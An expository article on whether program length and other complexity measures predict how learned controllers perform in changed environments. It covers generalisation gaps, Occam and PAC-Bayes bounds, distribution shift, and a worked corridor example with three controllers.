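# Does program complexity predict how learned controllers behave in new environments?

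## What counts as a controller, a new environment and complexity

A controller, or policy, is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to its next action. The rule in a thermostat is very simple, while the rule that steers a simulated racing car is more elaborate. Learning algorithms now produce many controllers by trying candidate rules in a set of training environments and adjusting or replacing them until they do well. The controller often then has to work under different conditions, such as on another track, in a building with another floor plan, or on a robot with worn joints. The people who deploy it would like to know beforehand whether it will work there.

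Complexity is an attractive predictor because anyone who has the controller can measure it before deployment. Counting the instructions in a program, or the sensors it reads, requires no trial in the new environment, which may be expensive or dangerous. There is also an old intuition that a short rule that fits many training cases has probably captured a general pattern, while a long one may have memorised the cases. Generalisation bounds make that intuition precise for new cases from the same source as the training cases. It is harder to determine whether the intuition also holds for environments of another kind, partly because "another kind" and "complexity" can each mean several things.

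### Controllers and returns

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition rule that gives the next state after each action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The return is the total reward a controller collects in an episode. It often gives less weight to later rewards by multiplying a reward received after t steps by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

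In a partially observable MDP the agent receives only an observation of the state, such as the view from a forward-facing camera. Two different states can then look the same, and a controller may need memory to tell them apart.

A controller can be a neural policy, which is a network of numerical weights, or a programmatic policy, which is a program in a chosen, usually small, language. A language whose operations suit one kind of task is a domain-specific language (DSL). *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) describes the DSL for Karel, a grid world in which an agent moves about and handles markers. The language has loops, conditionals, five actions such as `move` and `turnLeft`, and a few yes-or-no tests such as `frontIsClear`. Some programmatic policies come from genetic programming (GP), which repeatedly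 mutates, recombines and selects programs, and others come from language models that write code.

The same trained network can yield different controllers, depending on how its outputs are turned into actions. Many neural policies output a probability for each action, and the user must decide whether to sample from those probabilities or always take the most likely action. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, ran the same trained networks both ways on Procgen, a suite of video games whose levels a program generates from a random seed. In the game miner, on levels absent from training, sampling earned an average return of 5.93, always taking the most likely action earned 0.60, and random play earned 1.17. A complexity measure computed only from the weights would give both controllers the same score, even though one did much better than random play and the other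 did worse.

### Four ways for an environment to be new

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of environments by giving each member a context, which is a seed or a list of parameters that determines the level and stays constant during an episode. Training uses some contexts and testing uses others. If both sets come from the same distribution, the test is a held-out test. If the training distribution never or almost never produces the test contexts, it is an out-of-distribution (OOD) test. The standard Procgen protocol is a held-out test because it trains on 200 levels and tests on the full range of levels from the same generator, even though every test level may look unfamiliar.

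Four kinds of change matter for controllers.

- Start states: the goal, the obstacles or the agent begin in other places.
- Dynamics: the same action has a different effect, because the load is heavier or the floor more slippery.
- Scale: the map is larger or the task longer. Researchers have trained Karel controllers on small grids and tested them on grids of 100 by 100 cells.
- Observations: the underlying task stays the same while colours, camera angle or sensor noise change.

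Kirk and colleagues also count changes of reward, but a controller can hardly meet a new goal unless its input indicates that goal. They treat a larger map as a change of state, so they have no separate heading for scale. Scale has its own heading here because a program with a loop and a program with a fixed list of moves respond very differently to a larger map.

Of the 55 environments in the survey, 42 vary the states, 29 the observations and 19 the dynamics. Only one varies the dynamics alone. This is largely because rearranging or repainting objects takes less work than building a simulator with adjustable physics. Evidence about start states and appearances is therefore easier to find than evidence about changed dynamics.

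Different kinds of change can also reduce performance by different amounts. *Tape* (2026), a benchmark built on cellular automata (rows of cells that a fixed rule updates step by step), tests both new rules and longer episodes. Agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, succeeded in 7.0% of episodes under familiar rules. Success fell to 6.7% when episodes were twice as long, and to 4.2% when the rules were unfamiliar but the length was unchanged. The agents did poorly in every condition, so these figures reflect the benchmark's difficulty more than the agents' robustness, but a single out-of-distribution (OOD) score would have combined two rather different drops.

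OOD tests also differ in how far they are from the training conditions. Suppose a robot trains with light loads on rough floors and heavy loads on smooth ones. A heavy load on a rough floor is a new combination of familiar values, while a load heavier than any in training requires extrapolation. Both tests are OOD, but success in one is weak evidence about the other.

### The gap and the return

Much of the literature reports the generalisation gap:

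gap = average return in training environments − average return in test environments.

A small gap between training and held-out returns does not necessarily indicate robustness. Kirk and colleagues point out that a random policy has a gap of about zero because it does equally badly everywhere. In Keshari's results for the Procgen game heist, the trained networks earned 2.88 on held-out levels, statistically indistinguishable from the 3.15 of random play. Longer training raised the return on training levels to 6.94, against 3.54 for random play there, but did not change the held-out return, so the gap widened even though performance had not worsened on either set of levels.

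Selecting models by their gap has the same problem. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) note that choosing the image classifier with the smallest gap can favour one with lower accuracy on both the training images and the shifted ones. This is a clear risk for controllers, since a very short program may be too weak to have much of a gap. A complexity measure ought to predict the absolute test return, because that is what a user cares about. This return should preferably be reported beside the return of random play in the same environments.

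### Measures of complexity

Parameter count, the number of adjustable weights in a network, is the easiest complexity measure to obtain. However, it is the same for every network with a given architecture, trained or untrained, so it cannot be used to rank controllers with the same architecture.

Measures computed from the trained weights can distinguish such networks, but they may also vary with differences that hardly affect behaviour. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained one architecture on images of clothing and tracked its path norm, a quantity computed from the weights along each path from input to output. At the same learning rate, the norm began at about 100,000 with one optimiser and was near 0.1 with another, but the test error barely differed.

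Program size has a similar weakness. It is the number of nodes, tokens, instructions or characters in a program's text, so dead code can increase it without changing the program's actions. For example, a thousand instructions could sit under a condition that is never true. Evolved programs accumulate such code on their own, and GP researchers use the word "bloat" for growth without a matching gain in performance. Code that does run can also be longer than necessary. *Evolving Simple and Accurate Symbolic Regression Models via Asynchronous Parallel Computing* (Sambo, Azad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example 9x+6x+3x+2x+x, which equals 21x.

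Compressing a program's text before measuring its length reduces the effect of repeated code, since ten copies of a routine compress to little more than the length of one. The compressed length estimates the program's description length, the number of bits needed to specify it in a stated code. Hernández-Orallo (2013) measures controllers this way in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, writing each in a small policy language and compressing the text. The ideal measure would be Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and an ordinary compressor does not detect when two differently worded programs do the same thing.

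Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. A program written in one language can run in another with an interpreter in front of it, so an object's complexity in the two languages differs by at most the length of an interpreter. That constant hardly matters for very long objects, but for controllers of ten or fifty tokens it may exceed every difference under study.

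Minimum description length (MDL), a related idea, also counts mistakes. It favours the model that minimises the total number of bits needed to encode the model and the data given the model. Sambo and colleagues describe a GP system that scored a classifier by the length of its own code plus the length of a code for its errors, so a tiny program that errs constantly would not count as simple.

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a program. It is calculated from a graph whose nodes are blocks of instructions and whose edges are the possible jumps between them. For a single program, it equals edges minus nodes plus two. In ordinary structured code with two-way branches, this is the number of decisions plus one. A program without branches therefore scores 1 regardless of its length. A programmer can also reduce a high score to nearly 1 by moving a hundred `if` statements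 into a data table, without changing what the program does.

Another approach is to count the inputs a controller reads or the memory states it uses. The number of inputs is informative if an unneeded sensor could mislead the controller in a new environment, but it leaves out the computation that went into producing each input. Memory states can be counted in controllers that switch between modes. For example, Rajabpour and colleagues describe a parking controller that drives forward to the left, backs up to the right until it has cleared the car in front, and then straightens out. The number of modes gives a fair idea of this controller's memory but doesn't measure how complicated the conditions for switching are.

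Functional complexity measures how irregular a program's input-output behaviour is, regardless of its text. By this measure, sin(x) is more complex than the longer expression for 21x, and sin(9x) is more complex than sin(2x), though sin(9x) and sin(2x) are the same size. One method that Sambo and colleagues review approximates an evolved expression with polynomials and uses the degree required as the measure of complexity. Dead code does not affect such a measure, but the choice of inputs affects it greatly, since a function can be smooth over the range seen in training and highly irregular outside it.

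Compressibility of behaviour applies the same idea to what the agent does over time. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023) favours action sequences that a compressor can shorten, such as a regular gait. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) uses the number of bits needed to describe the actions once the states are known, written H(actions | states). *Robust Predictable Control* (2021) compresses sequences of observations, which limits the information the controller takes in.

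These quantities can differ sharply for the same controller. If a deterministic controller with discrete actions reacts to every small change in its sensor readings, its conditional entropy H(actions | states) is zero because the states determine each action, yet its action sequence may be incompressible. You et al. estimate this entropy with a trained network that predicts each action from the previous action and two neighbouring states, so in practice a controller counts as simple if that network can predict its actions easily.

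### Three controllers in a corridor

A small example shows how the measures and the tests interact. A robot stands in a corridor of cells numbered from left to right. Each level has a number painted on the wall, and an episode succeeds if the robot reaches the goal. In all ten training levels, the goal is to the robot's right.

Controller A always moves right. Controller B moves towards the goal. Controller C looks up the wall number in a table of the ten training levels, makes the move stored there, and stays put if the number isn't in the table.

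In a small language with a "direction to goal" operation, A is `move right`, which is two tokens, and B is `move direction goal`, which is three. C has a seven-token row for each level, starting with `if level = 1 move right else`, and a final `stay`, for a total of 71 tokens. In a second language that lacks only the direction operation, A and C are unchanged, but B becomes `if robot < goal move right else move left`, which is nine tokens.

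| Controller | Tokens, with direction operation | Tokens, without it | Training levels | New levels, goal right | New levels, goal left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always right | 2 | 2 | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| B: towards goal | 3 | 9 | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| C: table | 71 | 71 | succeeds | fails | fails |

All three programs have a perfect training return. In a held-out test on new levels with the goal on the right, the longest program fails and the two short ones succeed, as the old intuition suggests. Moving the goal to the left makes the test OOD, and both the shortest and the longest programs fail. The shortest, A, fails because it relies on a shortcut, a rule that works in training because of a coincidence that need not hold elsewhere. Shortness protects against memorising levels one by one, but not against relying on a coincidence that all the levels share.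 It may even favour such a shortcut, since a rule that uses the coincidence takes fewer tokens.

Other measures work no better. C has eleven independent paths, A has one, and B has one or two depending on the language. A is the simplest by number of inputs read because it reads none, which is also why it fails. Measures of behaviour on the training levels cannot distinguish the three controllers, because they all take only the action "right" there.

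The choice of language can even reverse the order. If the language has a single operation, `approach`, that means "move towards the goal", B shrinks to one token and becomes the shortest of the three, although its behaviour has not changed. The language's designer has put knowledge of the task into the vocabulary, which the token count does not include.

Researchers have found controllers very like A in trained networks. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a Procgen game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles competently and ran to the end, but generally ignored the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which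 agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level coped with coins anywhere. The remedy in both cases was a change to the training levels, which can be made without changing the number of weights in the network.

### What would show that complexity predicts

The most direct evidence would come from a ranking study, which tests whether ranking many controllers for one task by complexity also ranks them by test return. The controllers would all be written in one language and have the same training return, and the researcher would choose the complexity measure and the test environments before seeing any test results. Kendall's coefficient τ can summarize the result. Each pair of controllers scores +1 if the more complex one has the higher test return, −1 if it has the lower return and 0 for a tie, and τ is the sum of these scores divided by the number of pairs. A value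 of −1 would mean that the simpler controller had the higher return in every pair.

For the corridor, τ between size and success is −2/3 on the held-out levels and 0 when the goal moves left. Adding `approach` to the language changes the leftward value to −2/3 as well. Three controllers are far too few to establish anything, but this change shows why researchers must choose the language before they see the results and then keep it fixed.

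The best examples to follow for such a study come from image classification. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 networks to the same training loss and compared 40 complexity measures with the generalisation gap. They recognised that a training setting can change both a measure and the gap even if the measure has no influence on the gap. They therefore also computed the rank correlation τ within small groups of networks that differed in only one setting. A hypothetical measure that reflects only a network's depth would score 0.362 across the whole collection but 0.11 by the second, stricter method.

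Even the stricter score is an average, and *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) argues against averaging because a measure can do well overall but fail badly under one change. All the measures in that study had trouble predicting the effect of changing a network's width or depth, the changes closest to what most people mean by size. Nakai and colleagues applied the approach to corrupted images and found that a measure's success on clean test images does not reliably carry over to corrupted ones. These studies tested classifiers, so they provide a method and a warning but no direct evidence about controllers.

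A useful predictor should also provide information that the held-out return does not, since both are available before deployment. In the corridor, a held-out test already exposes C, so the hard part is telling A from B.

Testing whether making a given program smaller improves its test return is a different experiment from a ranking study, and the results can differ. Deleting dead code may halve a program and leave its return unchanged. Size could still predict failure across a whole collection if the runs that produce bloated programs also fit incidental features of the training levels. The effect of penalising length during the search is even harder to interpret, for two reasons that Jiang and colleagues give in the case of networks. The penalty may make optimisation harder, and the training algorithm may already favour simple solutions, so that an explicit penalty has no visible effect.

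Comparing representations, such as programs and neural networks, answers a third question: which kind of controller holds up better. A program's size in tokens cannot be compared directly with a network's size in weights, and the two usually also differ in other ways, including the inputs they receive and the rewards used to train them. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) shows how to control some of these differences. The study gave a language model the same recorded evidence from a puzzle game, made it organise its code in several prescribed ways, and tested the resulting programs on unseen events in modified versions of the game. Code organised strictly by object type predicted worst, although writing it used more tokens on average. Differences in evidence cannot explain this result, but the comparison covers only one game, and the programs model the game rather than choose actions.

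Four confounders can bias all of these designs, and training return is the most obvious. A two-token program that fails half the training levels will probably fail elsewhere too, so including it makes longer programs appear to generalize better.

Hernández-Orallo calls an environment easy if many simple policies do well in it. By this definition, hard tasks tend to require long programs and yield low returns in any test. A study that pools easy and hard tasks will therefore find that long programs do worse, even if program length does not predict returns within any one task.

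The available inputs limit what any controller can do. If the robot in the corridor cannot sense the goal, nobody can write controller B, and a study could compare only programs that fail. A small DSL often restricts the inputs as well as the program length, so success attributed to short programs may be due to the restricted inputs.

Search effort is the easiest confounder to overlook. Longer genetic programming runs tend to produce longer programs, and they also have more opportunities to fit the quirks of their training levels. If an algorithm tries programs in order of length, the size of the program it finds closely tracks how long it searched. Researchers can separate the effects of size and search effort only if they report how many candidates each search evaluated and compare controllers from searches with equal budgets.

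## What short descriptions guarantee in theory, and where the guarantee stops

A result often called the Occam bound makes precise the intuition that short rules generalise. It gives a lower limit on a controller's true mean return, the average over every environment the training distribution can produce. The limit depends on the controller's training return and description length. The proof is short and shows which assumption fails when the environment changes.

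### Deriving the Occam bound

Consider first a single controller that somebody wrote down before seeing any training environment. It runs in n environments, drawn independently from the training distribution, and its returns lie between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, limits the chance that the training mean is too high by t or more:

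P(training mean − true mean ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²)

With 1000 environments, the chance of an overestimate of 0.05 or more is below 1%.

A learned controller is a harder case because the training environments influenced the choice of controller. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example in which a learner must predict from a student's ID whether the student's birthday falls on an even or odd day. There are 2n students, and the learner sees a sample of n. It may choose any table that assigns an answer to each ID, so it can pick one that fits the sample perfectly. That table does no better than chance on the students outside the sample, who make up at least half of the total, so its expected error rate across all students is at least a quarter. Hoeffding's inequality holds for each table separately, but the learner chose this one because it fit the sample,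 so its perfect score there is misleading.

The remedy is a guarantee that holds for every possible controller at once, and so for whichever one the learner picks. Suppose each controller has a codeword in a prefix-free binary code, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another. An endless sequence of fair coin tosses begins with a given L-bit codeword with probability 2^(−L). No sequence can begin with two different codewords, so these probabilities add up to at most 1, which is known as the Kraft inequality.

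Now let δ be the total probability of failure that the user will accept, and give each controller the share δ × 2^(−L). Setting exp(−2nt²) equal to that share and solving for t gives the controller's penalty. The probability that at least one controller breaks its limit is no more than the sum of the shares (the union bound), which is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, every controller satisfies

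true mean return ≥ training mean return − √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

Here n is the number of environments, not time steps. Steps within an episode depend on one another, but each environment contributes only one number, its return.

The table applies the formula to programs in a language with 31 tokens and an end marker, so each symbol needs five bits. It uses δ = 0.05.

| Code length | Program size | Penalty with 1000 environments | Environments needed for a penalty of 0.1 |
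|---|---|---|---|
| 50 bits | 9 tokens | 0.14 | about 1,900 |
| 200 bits | 39 tokens | 0.27 | about 7,100 |
| 2000 bits | 399 tokens | 0.83 | about 69,500 |

A 399-token program is short for ordinary software, but with 1000 training environments its guarantee is very weak. Even a perfect training return of 1 would guarantee only that the true mean return is at least 0.17.

A held-out test usually gives a tighter guarantee than the Occam bound. The controller is fixed once training ends, so the penalty for testing it in fresh environments has no length term. With 100 fresh environments, the penalty is 0.12, which is smaller than the penalty for a nine-token program with 1000 training environments. The Occam bound is most useful when there are no environments to spare for testing, and it adds little when the controller already has a good held-out return.

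### Long programs and the choice of language

The bound is only a lower limit on the true return, so a long program's weak guarantee does not predict that it will fail. For example, a 2000-bit program with a training mean of 0.95 has a guaranteed return of about 0.12, but its true return may well be 0.95 too.

The proof works with any shares that add up to at most 1, even if they don't depend on program length. If a researcher lists a million programs before training, each thousands of bits long, and gives them equal shares, the penalty for whichever program scores best is √(ln(1,000,000/δ)/(2n)), or 0.09 with 1000 environments, regardless of that program's length. The penalty depends on how many programs the learner could have chosen from, and short programs have a small penalty because there are few of them. This argument does not apply directly to genetic programming, because its later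 candidates depend on how earlier ones scored, so the list is not fixed in advance.

The same reasoning explains why a network with many weights can have a useful bound. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) replaces L with the prefix-free Kolmogorov complexity of the trained model, and points out that many trained models compress well even when they have more parameters than training examples. The size of the compressed file plus the decompressor is an upper limit on that complexity. Using this limit as L still gives a valid guarantee, though a looser one.

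The code must be fixed before anyone sees the training environments. Otherwise a designer could wait to see which program wins, give it a one-bit codeword and reduce its penalty to about 0.04. A researcher can easily make a milder version of this mistake unintentionally, by adding an operation to a domain-specific language because early runs on the training levels needed it. Those levels have then shaped the code, so the resulting shorter programs no longer have a valid L unless the researcher draws new training environments.

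Even an honest choice of language can greatly affect the penalty, because a controller's description length can differ between two languages by as much as the length of an interpreter. If the interpreter takes 2000 bits, or only 250 characters, a controller that takes 50 bits in one language may need 2050 in the other, which raises its penalty from 0.14 to 0.84. The guarantee is still valid with the larger penalty, but it is too weak to be useful.

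A researcher who cannot decide between two languages can use both by adding one bit to the front of each program to indicate its language. For a thousand languages, ten bits are enough. This removes much of the arbitrariness in choosing a language, as long as the researcher writes the list of languages before the data exist, but it can't help if the language that suits the task is missing from the list.

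Stefansson and Johansson (2021), in *Computing Complexity-aware Plans Using Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure the complexity of the action sequence that a policy produces from a given start state. That complexity depends on the environment as well as the controller, so it cannot directly replace L, which has to be a property of the controller that is fixed before anyone samples the environments.

### Distance from a prior

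PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") generalise the idea of unequal shares. The user chooses a prior P, a probability distribution over controllers, before training. Training produces another distribution Q, and the agent draws a controller at random from Q whenever it acts in an environment. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true mean return under Q ≥ training mean return under Q − √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n))

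KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q/P) over controllers drawn from Q. It is zero when training leaves Q equal to the prior P, and it grows as Q concentrates on controllers that were unlikely under P. If Q consists of a single controller with prior probability 2^(−L), the divergence is L ln 2. Code length is therefore a special case, as *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) explains. With 1000 environments, the extra logarithm raises the penalty for a 50-bit program only from 0.137 to 0.145.

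In this framework, a huge network counts as simple if training has barely moved it from the prior, and a tiny program counts as complex if the prior gave it almost no weight. The guarantee's usefulness depends heavily on how good the prior was.

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, applied the bound to robots. They treated each environment as one data point and computed the loss from the controller's performance over an episode, so the theorem for supervised learning applied unchanged. In their first task, a simulated vehicle with a 20-ray depth sensor drove among 20 to 40 cylinders and failed if it hit anything. The controllers steered by a weighted sum of the inverses of the measured distances. In one version, training chose among 50 preset weightings, with a uniform prior. In another, it adjusted ten weights continuously. In the second task, a neural network controlled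 a robot grasping objects. In the third, a small drone flew between obstacles after training in simulation. All the guarantees hold with 99% probability.

| Task | Training environments | Guaranteed success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, 50 preset controllers | 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| Driving, 50 preset controllers | 1000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| Driving, 50 preset controllers | 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |
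| Driving, ten adjustable weights | 100 | 77.6% | 92.5% |
| Grasping, neural network | 2000 | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Drone, 100 preset controllers | 1000 (simulated) | 88.6% | 18 of 20 flights |

These guarantees are strong for so few environments, but they offer little support for program size as a predictor. The 50 driving controllers share one formula and differ only in its numbers, so their lengths don't meaningfully vary. The penalty is small because choosing among 50 options takes fewer than six bits. With 100 training environments, the controllers with ten adjustable weights had the lower guarantee but slightly higher measured success, so ranking the two methods by their guarantees would have put them in the wrong order.

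The grasping experiment offers some evidence that the penalty helps during training. A network with the same architecture succeeded on about 78% of new objects when trained without the penalty, compared with 82% when trained with it. Both networks had the same number of weights, so size cannot explain the difference, but they also differed in that only the one trained with the penalty drew its weights at random. The drone result is weaker support than it looks, because 18 successes in 20 flights are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 68% and 99%, and the guarantee strictly covers only the simulated environments.

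Later work has extended the method to other kinds of learning. Reinforcement learning often trains on long sequences of experience whose steps depend on one another, which breaks the independence assumption. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound that allows for this dependence through the mixing time, roughly how long it takes for the starting state to stop affecting the process. The paper obtains informative guarantees for Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used algorithm for continuous control. *PAC-DP* (2026) uses a PAC-Bayes objective to train diffusion policies, which produce robot actions by gradually removing noise. The resulting policies succeeded more often than standard diffusion policies in manipulation tasks, especially when training data were scarce. The tests included a physical Franka robot arm.

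### When the environments change

All the guarantees so far concern new environments from the training distribution. To see what happens under another distribution, let p(e) be the probability of environment e in training, q(e) its probability in testing, and R(e) the controller's mean return there. Then

training-distribution mean − test-distribution mean = Σ (p(e) − q(e)) R(e)

Since R(e) is between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when the controller earns 1 wherever p exceeds q and 0 everywhere else. Its value is then the sum of p(e) − q(e) over the environments that are more common in training. That quantity is the total variation distance between the two distributions, TV for short. The full guarantee becomes

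test mean return ≥ training mean return − Occam penalty − TV

For a 50-bit program with a mean training return of 0.95 over 1000 environments, the guaranteed return is 0.81 if the test environments follow the training distribution. If 30% of the test environments are of a kind that never occurs in training and the rest follow the training distribution, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.3 and the guaranteed return falls to 0.51. If the two distributions do not overlap at all, TV is 1 and the lower limit is negative, which gives no information because returns are never below 0.

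The term for the change of environment doesn't contain L, so it is the same for a program of nine tokens as for one of 399. Shortness therefore gives no protection against this part of the loss. More training environments don't reduce it either, because they shrink only the Occam penalty.

Majumdar and colleagues derived a related guarantee that replaces TV with a limit on the KL divergence between the two distributions of environments. They trained the vehicle among mostly small obstacles and tested it with obstacle sizes spread evenly over the same range, a divergence of 0.0819. With 5000 training environments, the guaranteed success rate was 80.3% and the measured rate was about 91.8%. The ordinary guarantee for the training distribution was 93.0%, which was probably too high for the test distribution, since even controllers trained directly on that distribution succeeded only 92.1% of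 the time. The change was also mild, because every obstacle size in the test could occur in training. If the test includes environments that training never produces, the KL divergence is infinite and this method also guarantees nothing.

A guarantee can still hold when the old and new environments don't overlap, if similar environments are known to produce similar results. Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, measure the change by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Two distributions can have no environments in common and still be close by this measure, as when every gust of wind becomes slightly stronger. The penalty for the change is this distance multiplied by the controller's sensitivity, a limit on how fast its cost can rise as the disturbances change.

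Herceg and Antunes tested this on a simulated system with a position and a velocity, subject to random disturbances, and shifted the average disturbance after training. The ordinary PAC-Bayes bound was too optimistic at every training set size. Their version held, and the controllers trained with it also performed better after the shift. The shift was no larger than the guarantee allowed for, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a user underestimates the change.

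Unlike TV, this penalty differs between controllers, so it could rank them. It would rank them by sensitivity, which has no fixed relation to length. A one-line rule that switches abruptly between full left and full right may turn a tiny disturbance into a large change in outcome, while a long table of smoothly varying commands may not.

### Two controllers that agree on every training environment

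For any training set, some pairs of controllers have the same training results but behave differently everywhere else, so a better proof would not make the bound hold when the distributions don't overlap.

For any controller F that does well in training, there is a program G that checks whether the current environment is in the training set, acts like F if it is, and acts differently from F if it isn't. F and G have identical training returns, and G is longer because it contains F and a check. The shorter program succeeds at test time if F's actions are correct in all the new environments, but the longer one succeeds if conditions have changed so that G's alternative actions are correct. The training environments are the same in both cases, so no measurement made in them can be used to tell which case the controller will face. The always-right and goal-seeking controllers in the corridor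 are a natural example of such a pair, with the longer one succeeding when the goal moves.

The check can be short. If the training levels are numbered 1 to 200 and the controller can read the level number, `level > 200` is enough. The construction works only if the inputs distinguish training environments from new ones, because a controller that receives exactly the same observations in both must treat them alike.

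None of this contradicts the Occam bound. Suppose F and G differ on 1% of the levels in the training distribution. The chance that 1000 independent draws miss all of those levels is about 4 in 100,000, so a training set of that size will almost certainly expose the difference. This protection depends on drawing the training and test levels from the same distribution. If the test levels come from a different one, the training draws may have had no chance of including anything like them. Justifying a preference for short programs then requires a further assumption about how the training and test environments are related, such as those behind two-part MDL arguments and bounds for changed start states.

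### Complexity and reward in a small agent language

Hernández-Orallo measured program complexity and reward for thousands of controllers written in one language, and such measurements are rare. The agent occupies one cell in a ring of 21, each containing 0 or 1, which a cellular automaton updates at every step. It observes its own cell and the two beside it, can move or stay, and can change the content of its cell. Its reward is higher when more 1s are nearby. The policy language has six instructions, which move a pointer through the agent's past observations and add to two counters whose final values determine the action.

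The study generated 1,900 random programs of 1 to 20 instructions. A simplifier removed redundant code, such as a step back followed by a step forward. The study then compressed each program's text with a standard Lempel–Ziv compressor, which shortens repeated patterns. It estimated Kolmogorov complexity as the compressed length minus the compressed length of an empty text. Each program ran for 300 steps under four automaton rules.

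Complexity and reward were almost unrelated, with rank correlations of 0.12, 0.03, 0.17 and 0.09 under the four rules. Hernández-Orallo suggests that even this slight advantage for complex programs may come from the order of the options in the language. The best reward found among programs up to a given complexity did rise with complexity, with correlations from 0.70 to 0.94, but some positive correlation was inevitable because a running maximum can never fall. The plots show that the best reward appeared at complexity 3 under one rule and only at 11 under another.

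Those positions are not very stable. In a second version of the experiment, each program started from the state the previous one had left behind. When the sample in this version was made five times as large, the complexity of the simplest top-scoring program under one rule rose from 7 to 15, because the larger sample contained a better and more complicated program.

These measurements were made to compare the difficulty of environments, and they provide no evidence about transfer. In the main version, every program started from the same position on the same pattern, and nobody tested whether a program's reward under one set of conditions predicted its reward under another. Starting each program from the state the previous program left does vary the initial conditions, but each program still ran only once under each rule, so there is no pair of scores to compare. The programs were also random,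 whereas a learned controller has already been selected for high training reward. The set-up would suit a ranking study well, since the calculations take minutes on a personal computer and other starting patterns or automaton rules could serve as the test environments.

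## Theories of generalisation when the environment changes

The Occam bound makes the same allowance for a change of environment whether a controller is short or long. A theory in which complexity matters after such a change therefore needs an extra assumption about how the old and new environments are related. Two theories from 2026 make such assumptions. One, from work on image classification, uses description length to predict which cue a learner will rely on. The other, from reinforcement learning, bounds an agent's loss based on which situations the agent treats as alike.

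### Learning as compression

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats a learner as a compressor. Suppose a sender has N labelled examples and a receiver has the same examples without the labels. The sender transmits a model p, which takes L(p) bits, and then the labels, encoded using the model's predictions. A label takes one bit if the model gave it a probability of 50%, about 0.014 bits at 99%, and 6.6 bits at 1%.

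Some of the cost of the labels is unavoidable, because the labels may be partly random. The rest comes from the difference between the model's predictions and the true probabilities p*. The average excess per example is the KL divergence D_KL(p*‖p), measured here in bits. The unavoidable part is the same for every model, so the minimum description length principle selects the model that minimises

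L(p) + N × D_KL(p*‖p)

The sender sends the model once but sends the excess bits for every example. When the training set is small, a model that takes few bits to describe therefore gives a shorter total message, even if it predicts rather badly. With a large training set, the total is shorter with an accurate model, even if that model takes many bits to describe. The theory assumes that trained neural networks behave like whichever model gives the shortest total message.

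The training examples come from a mixture of environments, and the mixture changes at test time. Marty and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of water birds and land birds. A shortcut model relies on the background, which usually shows water behind water birds, while a robust model relies on the bird itself. An environment-specific model infers from other details which environment a photograph comes from, then uses every regularity that holds there. It predicts best in training but can fail in a new environment.

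### When the robust model wins

In the contest between the shortcut and the robust model, the robust model takes more bits but has a smaller excess. Writing L and D for each model's bits and excess, the robust model has the lower total cost when

N > N_min = (L_robust − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_robust)

In the contest with the environment-specific model, the robust model is the simpler one and predicts less well in training. It has the lower total cost when

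N < N_max = (L_specific − L_robust) / (D_robust − D_specific)

Suppose the shortcut takes 20 bits and has an excess of 0.1 bits per example, the robust model takes 60 bits with an excess of 0.02, and the environment-specific model takes 400 bits with no excess. Then N_min is (60 − 20)/(0.1 − 0.02) = 500 and N_max is (400 − 60)/0.02 = 17,000.

| Training examples | Shortcut, total bits | Robust, total bits | Environment-specific, total bits | Cheapest |
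|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 62 | 400 | shortcut |
| 500 | 70 | 70 | 400 | shortcut and robust tie |
| 5,000 | 520 | 160 | 400 | robust |
| 17,000 | 1,720 | 400 | 400 | robust and environment-specific tie |
| 100,000 | 10,020 | 2,060 | 400 | environment-specific |

With fewer than 500 examples, the learner fails in new environments because its model is too simple, and with more than 17,000 it fails because its model is too complex. A user who knew only the model's description length could not tell whether a shorter or longer model would transfer better.

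The window disappears if the robust model takes more than 324 bits to describe, with the same excess of 0.02. At 3,800 examples, the shortcut and the environment-specific model both total 400 bits, while the robust model totals more, so it is not the cheapest at any N. The learner then goes straight from the shortcut to the environment-specific model.

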